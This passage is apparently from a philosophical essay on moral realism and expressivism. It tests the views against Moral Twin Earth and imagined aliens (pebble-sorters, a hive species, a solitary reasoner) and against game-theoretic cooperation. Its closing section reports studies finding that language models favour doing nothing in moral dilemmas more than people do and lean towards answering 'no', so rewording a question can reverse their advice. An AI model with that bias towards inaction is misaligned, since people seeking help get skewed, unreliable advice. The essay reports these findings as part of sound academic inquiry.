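Expressivists can explain the dispute without finding a property that both sides are talking about. On their view, the Earthling who calls pushing the man "right" expresses support for it, or a plan to push in such cases, and the twin expresses opposition, or a plan not to push. They disagree because nobody can carry out both plans. This also explains why learning what regulates their words wouldn't end the argument. The view fits the dam case too, because we can't both leave the stone in place and let the sorter take it.

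But people can have conflicting aims without disagreeing. Two passengers may both want the last seat on a train, and each may think it reasonable for the other to want it. An expressivist can say that moral plans are more general than this. When I judge that the sorter ought to leave the stone, I am planning for anyone in its position, including myself if I were a sorter. This is a better account of moral disagreement, but some sorters might plan only for sorters and not care what humans do. We would still have to stop them, but they would have no view about what humans should do that we could dispute.

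Realists also challenge expressivists to explain how moral arguments work if neither side is trying to get the moral facts right. The expressivist can say that people who argue look for false non-moral beliefs and inconsistent plans. If neither side has such beliefs or plans, we can still condemn the sorter, but we can't say that it has failed to discover a moral fact.

A realist can borrow part of this explanation. Väyrynen notes that philosophers such as David Plunkett and Tim Sundell doubt that people must refer to the same property to disagree. So Boyd could say that "right" refers to different properties on the two planets, but that the Earthling and the twin still disagree about what to do. Realism would survive, but the facts it describes would not settle whether to push the man.

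### Which concept to follow

Suppose that "ought" refers to one property and the sorters' word, which we can write as "ought*", refers to another. We ought to leave the stone in the dam, and we ought* to take it. Humans and sorters know that both claims are true, so neither side has made a factual mistake. Eklund's worry is about what would then make our concept the one to follow.

We could say that we ought to do what we ought to do. That is true, but the sorters can reply that we ought* to do what we ought* to do. The same problem arises if we say that following "ought" is more rational, because they may have a concept, rational*, that favours following "ought*".

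Clarke-Doane, who makes this argument, grants that realism could still be true. Boyd himself accepted that two communities could use their words for different subjects, each independent of what anyone believed. But many realists want moral facts to settle what to do, and Clarke-Doane argues that no fact can. Even if the sorters' word stood for no property, we could still ask whether to act on the property ours stands for.

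The most direct reply is that knowing what we ought to do settles what to do, so no question remains. Clarke-Doane answers that if "settles" describes a fact, the sorters can say that the facts about "ought*" *settle\** it. If "settles" expresses a commitment to act, the expressivist was right about what ends deliberation. He thinks the only people who avoid this problem are non-cognitivists who treat "what ought I to do?" as another way of asking what to do.

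A realist may suspect that the question "which concept *should* we follow?" is confused. The answer is our concept if "should" is our word and the sorters' concept if it is theirs, and it is unclear what a neutral "should" would mean. This removes the impression that we have overlooked a fact, but it doesn't give us anything to say to a sorter that the sorter couldn't say back to us.

If Wedgwood is right, the problem doesn't arise in this form, because any word that plays the role of "ought" refers to the same property. The sorters then can't have a rival concept that makes taking the stone correct. A realist who wants to say that the sorters are missing something has a strong reason to hope that a word's role fixes its reference, but Wedgwood still has to explain how it does.

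### Translating an alien's word as "wrong"

An observer can make progress before philosophers agree about meaning. The evidence would have to come from how the aliens use the word *vel* and what they do as a result.

| What the observer sees | Translations this counts against |
|---|---|
| The aliens usually avoid *vel* acts, even when they would profit and nobody would find out | "Risky", "likely to be punished" |
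| They resent others who do such acts, and try to make amends for their own | "Foolish", "unhealthy" |
| They sometimes call a law or a popular custom *vel* | "Illegal", "unusual" |
| They argue about what is *vel*, give reasons, and admit past mistakes | "Disgusting to me" |
| Their reasons are often about how an act affects someone | "Badly made", "incorrect" as said of a heap |

The observer should also check how *vel* is related to other words. If it means "wrong", the aliens should not say that an act is *vel*, all things considered, and also that there is nothing against doing it. No single observation is decisive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a depressed, weak-willed or evil person may sincerely make a moral judgement and feel no motivation to act on it. So a few aliens who ignore *vel* don't refute the translation, but if none of them ever cared whether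 an act was *vel*, "wrong" would be a poor translation.

The last row of the table is the most open to dispute, because it concerns what the word is about as well as how the aliens use it. R. M. Hare would probably have thought that row unnecessary. In 1952, he imagined a missionary among cannibals who apply their word for "good" to people who collect many scalps. Hare thought the word still meant "good", because they used it to commend people. By that standard, the sorters' "incorrect" could come close to meaning "wrong", since they avoid incorrect heaps, argue about them and have gone to war over them.

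It seems better to require that a moral word be at least partly about how individuals treat each other, without requiring the aliens to share our verdicts. If we refused to translate *vel* as "wrong" until they applied it to burning a cat alive, we would learn nothing from their agreement about the cat, because our translation would guarantee it. Some agreement is still likely. Väyrynen observes that many acts have both the property that regulates "good" on Earth and the one that regulates it on Moral Twin Earth, so the two populations would agree about many ordinary cases. The sorters' word for a heap of 8 isn't about how individuals treat each other, so by this test it doesn't mean "wrong". They may have another word that does, perhaps one they use when somebody steals a neighbour's pebbles.

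## Which steps an alien could carry out and what it could conclude

Once we can tell which alien word means "wrong", we can ask what the aliens call wrong and whether careful reasoning would lead them towards our answers. In *The Descent of Man* (second edition, 1874), Darwin expected many kinds of intelligent animal to have a conscience, but not all the same one. If people grew up in exactly the same conditions as hive-bees, he wrote, unmarried women would "think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers", mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would interfere.

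He reasoned that a social animal always feels some pull towards its companions, whereas hunger passes once it has eaten. An animal with a good memory would recall giving in to a passing impulse, feel dissatisfied, and conclude that it ought to have followed the lasting one. Once it could talk, it would also learn what its community expected. All this could happen in any intelligent social species, but the lasting impulse would lead different species to act in different ways.

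Henry Sidgwick replied that a "superior bee" would look for a milder way to limit the population. Darwin doubted this because, by his account, many human societies had resorted to infanticide despite their intelligence.

We could learn how deeply the bees disagree with us by asking whether they would still kill their brothers in a year when the hive had food to spare. If they wouldn't, they may only be applying a familiar principle, that the community must not starve, in harsher conditions than ours. If they would, they disagree with us about more than the facts.

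Street uses similar cases in her evolutionary argument against realism. She suggests that if humans had evolved like the social insects, we might feel an overwhelming pull to serve the community and value our own survival only because it was useful to others.

The philosopher Michael Ruse discussed this in a 1985 essay, *Is Rape Wrong on Andromeda?* According to *Xenophilosophy and the Knowledge of Ourselves* (Asla, 2017), Ruse doubted that the prohibition of rape would hold on every planet, since it might depend on accidents of human sexuality, but thought that aliens might share the principle of seeking the greatest happiness. These positions are compatible because a species that reproduced by releasing spores would not need a rule against rape, but could agree that it is wrong to violate someone's body against their will.

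A year later, Ruse and Wilson (1986) went further in *Moral Philosophy as Applied Science*. They could easily conceive of an intelligent species that considered cannibalism, incest and killing one's parents highly moral. In their view, "no abstract moral principles exist outside the particular nature of individual species". Richards (2019) argues in *The Fermi Paradox in Evolutionary Ethics* that a radically different alien morality is impossible, although he agrees with Darwin that human morality comes from an evolved capacity.

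### Three aliens and what they have to work with

Suppose that three aliens, all as good at logic and science as we are, try to follow the procedure that human inquirers use.

- The *social alien* lives and trades with many individuals it isn't related to, and feels pain and sympathy.
- The *hive alien* lives in a colony of sisters who serve their mother, the queen. It feels pain, but its sympathy stops at the edge of the hive, which it would readily die to defend.
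- The *solitary reasoner* hatches alone and feels neither pain nor sympathy. Its main aim is to finish a map of the stars.

Kracher (2006), in *Meta-Humans and Metanoia*, warns that imaginary aliens reflect the philosophy of whoever invents them. These three aliens can help us see which moral conclusions depend on which feelings and interests, but they aren't evidence of what lives on other planets.

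Kracher also thinks that aliens are mostly useless in moral arguments if they could not exist in a universe like ours. The solitary reasoner is the most doubtful of the three, because building a science normally takes generations of shared work, but we can suppose that this reasoner found another species' scientific library. Solitary intelligence is plausible, since octopuses mostly live alone yet solve new problems. Nautilus' *Do Aliens Have Inalienable Rights* points out that our last common ancestor with octopuses was a worm-like creature that lived 600 million years ago, so minds have evolved at least twice on Earth.

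| Step | Social alien | Hive alien | Solitary reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing starting judgements | Has many, about cheating, kindness and fair shares | Has many, mostly about duty to the hive | Has judgements about its own aims, but none about what it owes anyone |
| Testing their stability | Can put the same case to many individuals in different words | Can do the same, but sisters may all make the same mistakes | Can test only itself, and may remember its first answer |
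| Tracing their causes | Can ask which judgements group life would have produced anyway | Can ask the same about its devotion to the hive | Can study the causes of other species' moral judgements |
| Fitting them to principles | Has to reconcile loyalty to friends with fairness to strangers | Has few conflicts within the hive and more about outsiders | Can fit principles to other species' judgements, but has no moral judgements of its own |

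The differences in the first row affect all the others. For example, Ruse and Wilson report that human children who grow up in close contact before the age of about six rarely feel strong sexual attraction to each other later. This happened even among unrelated children in Israeli kibbutzim, whose elders would have been happy for them to marry. An alien without this early sensitive period could learn that inbreeding harms offspring and condemn it for that reason. But it might see nothing wrong with a sexual relationship between adult siblings who couldn't have children, whereas many humans would still object.

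The solitary reasoner is the hardest case. It could become an expert on human ethics and predict which principles we would accept in reflective equilibrium, much as an atheist can learn which foods a religion forbids. But to draw moral conclusions of its own, it would need a starting judgement that doesn't come from social feelings.

Philosophers have proposed several sources for such a judgement. We can compare them by asking whether they would lead an alien to accept four familiar claims: that needless suffering is bad, that agreements should be kept, that kin take priority, and that everyone counts equally.

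### Reason alone

Immanuel Kant thought reason was enough to discover moral truths. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he argued that the moral law holds for all rational beings, not only humans. In 1755, as Asla describes, he had speculated that the inhabitants of planets far from the sun are made of finer matter than we are and are less influenced by the passions.

Kant tests the principle behind an action by asking whether we could will that everyone act on it. Suppose I need money and consider borrowing it on a false promise to repay. If everyone in need did this, nobody would believe such promises, and I couldn't get money by making one. So I can't consistently will both my plan and a world where everyone follows it.

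The solitary reasoner has never made a promise, but it can follow this argument as easily as a proof in geometry. It may still ask why it should care what would happen if everyone lied, since not everyone will.

Kant's argument for helping others would be even less persuasive to it. He says nobody can will a world where people never help each other, because anyone may come to need help. This is true of humans and probably of the social alien, but a being that never needed help could will such a world without obstructing its own aims.

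Christine Korsgaard tries to get further by starting from what it takes to act for a reason at all. The argument of *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) runs roughly as follows:

1. A reflective being can step back from a desire and ask whether it is a reason to act.
2. It answers by relying on some description under which it values itself, such as parent, friend or astronomer.
3. It needs such descriptions only because it is a being that acts for reasons.
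4. So if it treats anything as a reason, it must value being such a being.
5. Reasons are public, so whatever makes its own nature valuable to it gives others a reason too, and their nature gives it a reason in the same way.
6. So it must value every being that acts for reasons.

If this argument worked, even the solitary reasoner would have to accept that all reasoners matter. But the fifth step is doubtful. Korsgaard argues that reasons can't be private, any more than the meanings of words can. Yet I can understand my chess opponent's reason for taking my queen without having any reason to help him do it. The solitary reasoner could likewise understand other beings' reasons without having any reason to help them.

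David Enoch's objection in *Agency, Shmagency* (2006) would apply even if every step succeeded. Suppose nobody counts as an agent unless they value other agents. The alien can reply that it is a "shmagent", which is very like an agent but doesn't value other agents. Someone who pushes chess pieces around with no interest in checkmate isn't playing chess, but that is a criticism only if they have a reason to play. Korsgaard would likewise have to show that the alien has a reason to be an agent.

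Luca Ferrero and others reply that nobody can quit being an agent the way they can quit chess, because anyone who asks whether to be an agent is already looking for reasons and therefore acting as one. Enoch answers that someone who could never stop playing chess might still have no reason to care about winning.

The reply is also weak because the agency nobody can escape involves very little. The solitary reasoner exercises it whenever it decides which star to observe next. Korsgaard has to show that this minimal agency entails a richer kind, which includes valuing other agents. Unless she can, reason alone requires only that the alien be consistent and choose effective means to its ends, and it could do both while remaining indifferent to everyone else.

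Reason alone is also unlikely to establish that kin come first, because logic doesn't single out relatives. If Korsgaard's argument succeeded, it would directly protect beings that can reason, but protecting animals that suffer and can't reflect would require a further argument.

### The logic of cooperation

An alien that doesn't value others may still have to deal with them. Suppose two aliens regularly exchange goods, and each time both must decide whether to deliver what they promised or cheat. The table shows how much each possible outcome is worth to one of them.

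| | Partner delivers | Partner cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver | 3 | 0 |
| Cheat | 5 | 1 |

If they meet only once, each does better by cheating, whatever the other does. A cheater gets 5 instead of 3 if the other doesn't cheat, and 1 instead of 0 if the other does. So both cheat and get 1 each, although they would have had 3 each if neither had cheated.

Now suppose that after each exchange there is a probability *p* that they will meet again. Each delivers until the other cheats, and then cheats forever. The expected number of exchanges, including the present one, is 1/(1 − *p*), so an alien that always delivers expects

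3/(1 − *p*)

An alien that cheats now gets 5 once, then 1 in every later exchange, for a total of

5 + *p*/(1 − *p*)

Delivering is at least as good as cheating when 3 ≥ 5(1 − *p*) + *p*, or when *p* is at least 1/2. If *p* is 0.9, delivering is worth 30 and cheating 14. If *p* is 0.2, delivering is worth 3.75 and cheating 5.25.

All three aliens could discover this reasoning, because it doesn't require pain, sympathy or shared ancestry. Even the solitary reasoner would have grounds to keep its agreements with a regular trading partner, though it would cheat if it knew a deal was the last one. Most humans, however, think a promise to a dying friend still binds after the friend's death, when no further exchange is possible.

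The social alien might agree with us about the promise to the dying friend. Ruse and Wilson suggest that people cooperate better if they believe in an objective morality than if they calculate their advantage every time, and that we evolved this false belief for that reason. The social alien could have evolved a similar belief for the same reason, in which case its agreement with us would not be evidence that promises to the dead are binding.

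The mathematics does not guarantee fairness either. Suppose one alien cheats in every second exchange and its partner tolerates this, but any other cheating ends their cooperation for good. The first alien averages 4 per exchange and the second only 1.5. When *p* is 0.9, neither can gain by deviating, because the exploited partner would get only 1 per exchange if cooperation ended. So two aliens could work out the consequences of cooperation perfectly and still settle into a pattern that most of us would call exploitation.

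In *Evolution and Moral Realism* (2017), Kim Sterelny and Ben Fraser argue that one important strand of moral thinking evolved to track facts about cooperation and the practices that support or undermine it. True beliefs about these facts helped our ancestors manage their social lives. This answers part of Street's challenge, since it explains why true moral beliefs would have been useful. Sterelny and Fraser claim to vindicate morality only in part, because moral thinking has other origins too.

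If moral facts are of this kind, an alien with good enough science can discover them. The solitary reasoner could learn which practices keep a society together, but that knowledge would not make it care whether one did stay together. It could also find that different practices suit different species. Ruse and Wilson see no evidence that any moral premises would be best for the survival of every civilised species. A rule against cheating might be useful to almost all of them, but rules about property or marriage would depend on how a species lives.

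The cooperative route also fails to protect those who have nothing to offer and can't retaliate. Asla retells a story by Joel Kupperman (1991) about the Throgs, who conquer the Earth with superior technology and discover that they enjoy watching humans flayed alive. Philosophers try to persuade them to stop. But the Throgs think duties come only from agreements between equals or from the general conditions of Throg life, and neither gives them any duty to humans.

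In the trading example, delivering is worthwhile because the other side could stop cooperating. A Throg that can take what it wants gets 5 every time, so delivering is never better, however likely the two sides are to meet again. We are in the same position with chickens. If the philosophers proposed Rawls's imaginary choice, in which nobody knows their own place in society, the Throgs would ask why they should reason as if they didn't know theirs, and the answer would have to be moral.

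The hive alien has little need to bargain with its sisters, because their interests are much the same as its own. It may have to trade with other hives, and could learn to keep agreements with them. Its devotion to relatives has a different explanation, which is that a gene that leads animals to help their relatives can spread because the relatives often carry copies of it. In a species that inherits genes as we do, full siblings have a one in two chance of sharing a particular rare gene. If an animal gives up one of its own offspring so that a sibling can have three more, those three are expected to spread the gene as much as 1.5 of the animal's own offspring would, which is more than the one it gave up.

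The solitary reasoner could check this calculation and understand why other species put their kin first, but it would have no reason to conclude that they should do so.

### Shared suffering

If people learn that pain is bad by feeling it, as Sinhababu and Hewitt argue, then social and hive aliens that feel pain could learn it the same way. The solitary reasoner can't get this experience from its library. Octopuses give some reason to expect pain on other planets, since they seem to have evolved minds separately from us and they recoil from injury as we do. Pain is also a useful warning for almost any animal that can move away from danger.

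If aliens feel pain because it helped their ancestors avoid injury, their belief that pain is bad is not fully independent of ours. Realists who rely on introspection can reply that evolution gave both species a way to observe that pain is bad, just as it gave both eyes, while an antirealist will say that it gave both the same aversion to pain.

Caring about pain outside their own group is a further step for these aliens. According to an old theory, we feel sympathy because seeing another person suffer reminds us of our own suffering. Darwin objected that a stranger's suffering should then affect us as much as a friend's, and it doesn't. He thought that other animals sympathize only with members of their own community. If he was right, the hive alien might grieve for an injured sister and feel nothing for an injured outsider.

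The hive alien could still reason about the difference between its sisters and outsiders. Suppose it meets a wounded worker from another hive who has the same nerves, cries out in the same way and tries equally hard to escape. It already thinks that her suffering would be bad if she were a sister. To keep ignoring her suffering, it has to believe that hive membership determines whether suffering matters. Many humans believe something similar about their own families or countries, so we can't assume that reflection would change its mind. The social alien is more likely to extend its concern, because it already sympathises with individuals who aren't its relatives.

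The solitary reasoner knows which nerves carry pain signals and what animals do to avoid pain, but it has never felt pain itself. It is in much the same position as a scientist who knows everything about light but has never seen colour. It could take our word that pain is bad, but its agreement would then add nothing to our evidence, since it would be repeating our testimony. Its refusal to agree would add nothing either, because it lacks the experience that convinced us.

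### Truths built into moral concepts

Terence Cuneo and Russ Shafer-Landau propose a way to discover moral truths that doesn't depend on what an alien feels. In *The Moral Fixed Points* (2014), they argue that some moral claims are conceptual truths, which are true because of the nature of the concepts involved. Two of their examples are that it is wrong to torture others just for fun and that it is wrong to break a promise someone is relying on merely because keeping it would be inconvenient. They mean that such acts are wrong unless something outweighs their wrongness, an idea similar to W. D. Ross's *prima facie* duties.

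On their view, these claims hold for beings like us in worlds like ours, and someone who rejects one of them doesn't fully understand the concept of wrongness. A set of rules that excluded such claims would not count as a morality.

This would give the solitary reasoner a way to learn moral truths without feeling anything. It could study the concept of wrongness as it might study the concept of a prime number, and work out that recreational torture is wrong. It could also reach the claims about suffering and promises, at least in these modest forms. The list offers less support for the others. It includes the claim that other people's interests sometimes matter morally, which is much weaker than the claim that everyone counts equally, and it doesn't include the claim that kin come first.

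Darwin's bees could accept all of these claims. They kill their brothers from a sense of duty, not for fun, so they could consistently condemn torturing others for fun. Even if Cuneo and Shafer-Landau are right, then, two species could agree on all the fixed points and still disagree about killing one's family.

An error theorist will object that a concept can't guarantee that anything falls under it. It may have been part of the concept of phlogiston that burning things release it, but there is no phlogiston. Similarly, the concept of wrongness may imply that *if* anything is wrong, torture for fun is, without showing that anything is wrong. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau would answer that their claims are not conditional. But this implies that philosophers who have spent their careers on the concept of wrongness don't understand it, which is harder to believe than the usual criticism that error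 theorists are mistaken about the world.

The Throgs could also accept the whole argument and agree that flaying humans is wrong in our sense of the word, but say that they guide their lives by a different concept. Learning our concept doesn't solve this problem, which the pebble-sorters also raised.

### What the aliens' answers would tell us

How much each alien could conclude about the four claims depends on which of these arguments succeed. The table is based on the assumptions that Korsgaard's argument fails and that Cuneo and Shafer-Landau may be right.

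| Claim | Social alien | Hive alien | Solitary reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needless suffering is bad | Likely to accept it, from its own pain and its sympathy for others | Likely to accept it within the hive, and might extend it to outsiders | Could accept it on testimony or by studying the concept of wrongness |
| Agreements bind | Likely to accept it, perhaps even when cheating would pay | Could accept it in dealings with other hives | Would keep agreements that pay, and might learn that breaking others is wrong |
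| Kin come first | Likely to accept it if it raises its own young | Likely to accept an extreme version | Has no reason to accept it |
| Everyone counts equally | Could accept it by extending its sympathy | Unlikely to accept it, since it values its hive above all others | Has no favourites, but might give everyone else no weight at all |

We would expect to agree with the social alien about a lot whether or not realism is true. Vacchablogga's *Moral realism and alien invasions* (2019) argues that aliens are more likely to share our moral beliefs if realism is true, because they could then discover the same moral truths, just as they could discover that nothing travels faster than light. It grants that similar evolutionary pressures might produce the same beliefs even if realism is false, but argues that agreement would still be less likely in that case.

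How much an alien's agreement should raise our confidence in realism depends on the alien and the claim. Even if realism were false, the social alien would probably agree that promises bind, so its agreement should barely change our confidence. If the solitary reasoner concluded, without human help, that everyone counts equally, that would be much stronger evidence for realism, because the conclusion would be very surprising if realism were false. If it didn't reach that conclusion, we would learn little, because we would not have expected much from a reasoner with so little to start from.

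If Richards is right that a radically different moral system is impossible because of how moral capacities evolve, then aliens with such capacities would broadly agree with us whether or not realism is true. Their agreement could be evidence for realism only if they could have reached different moral views.

Non-naturalists could explain disagreement by saying that the alien lacks a relevant experience or has inherited a bias. Both explanations are reasonable for the solitary reasoner and the hive alien. But the aliens could say the same about us, and a realist who explained every disagreement this way could not reasonably treat agreement as confirmation. A naturalist such as Sterelny or Fraser would have more to check, because the two species could test their beliefs about which practices support cooperation against what happens in their societies.

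Antirealists would respond in different ways. In Sommers's *An Interview with Michael Ruse*, for example, Ruse calls morality "an invention of the genes rather than of humans". On that view, different genes should produce different moralities, and agreement from another social species would show only that similar conditions had produced a similar invention. It would be much harder to explain why a solitary reasoner whose ancestors had never needed morality arrived at the same morality as humans.

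Street would expect an alien's reasons to depend on what the alien values. She could accept that the hive alien has reason to kill its brothers, if that judgement survives full reflection, while we have reason to stop it. Such disagreement would not count against her view, but it would be a problem for Korsgaard's. Korsgaard also denies that moral truth is independent of the standpoint of agents, but she thinks that the same conclusions follow from any reasoner's standpoint. If a solitary reasoner considered her argument carefully, made no identifiable mistake and remained indifferent to other reasoners, she would have to explain how.

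### Language models as a test case

Language models are the closest existing example of reasoners built differently from us. In 2025, Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder compared several models with human participants and found that the models favoured doing nothing in moral dilemmas more than people did. Most models also leaned towards answering "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice. These biases probably came from the training that turns a model into a chatbot. In a separate 2025 study, Danica Dillion and colleagues found that Americans rated moral advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o as slightly more trustworthy and correct than advice from a *New York Times* ethics columnist.

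Neither result makes a model an independent source of evidence about morality. Brophy (2025) explains in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* that models first learn from vast amounts of human text, which reflects human values and biases. Developers then adjust them using people's rankings of their answers. A model that condemns torture may be repeating judgements from these sources, and several models may agree because their sources are the same. A model trained without any human moral judgements, in either its text or its raters' choices, would provide much better evidence if it reached moral conclusions at all.
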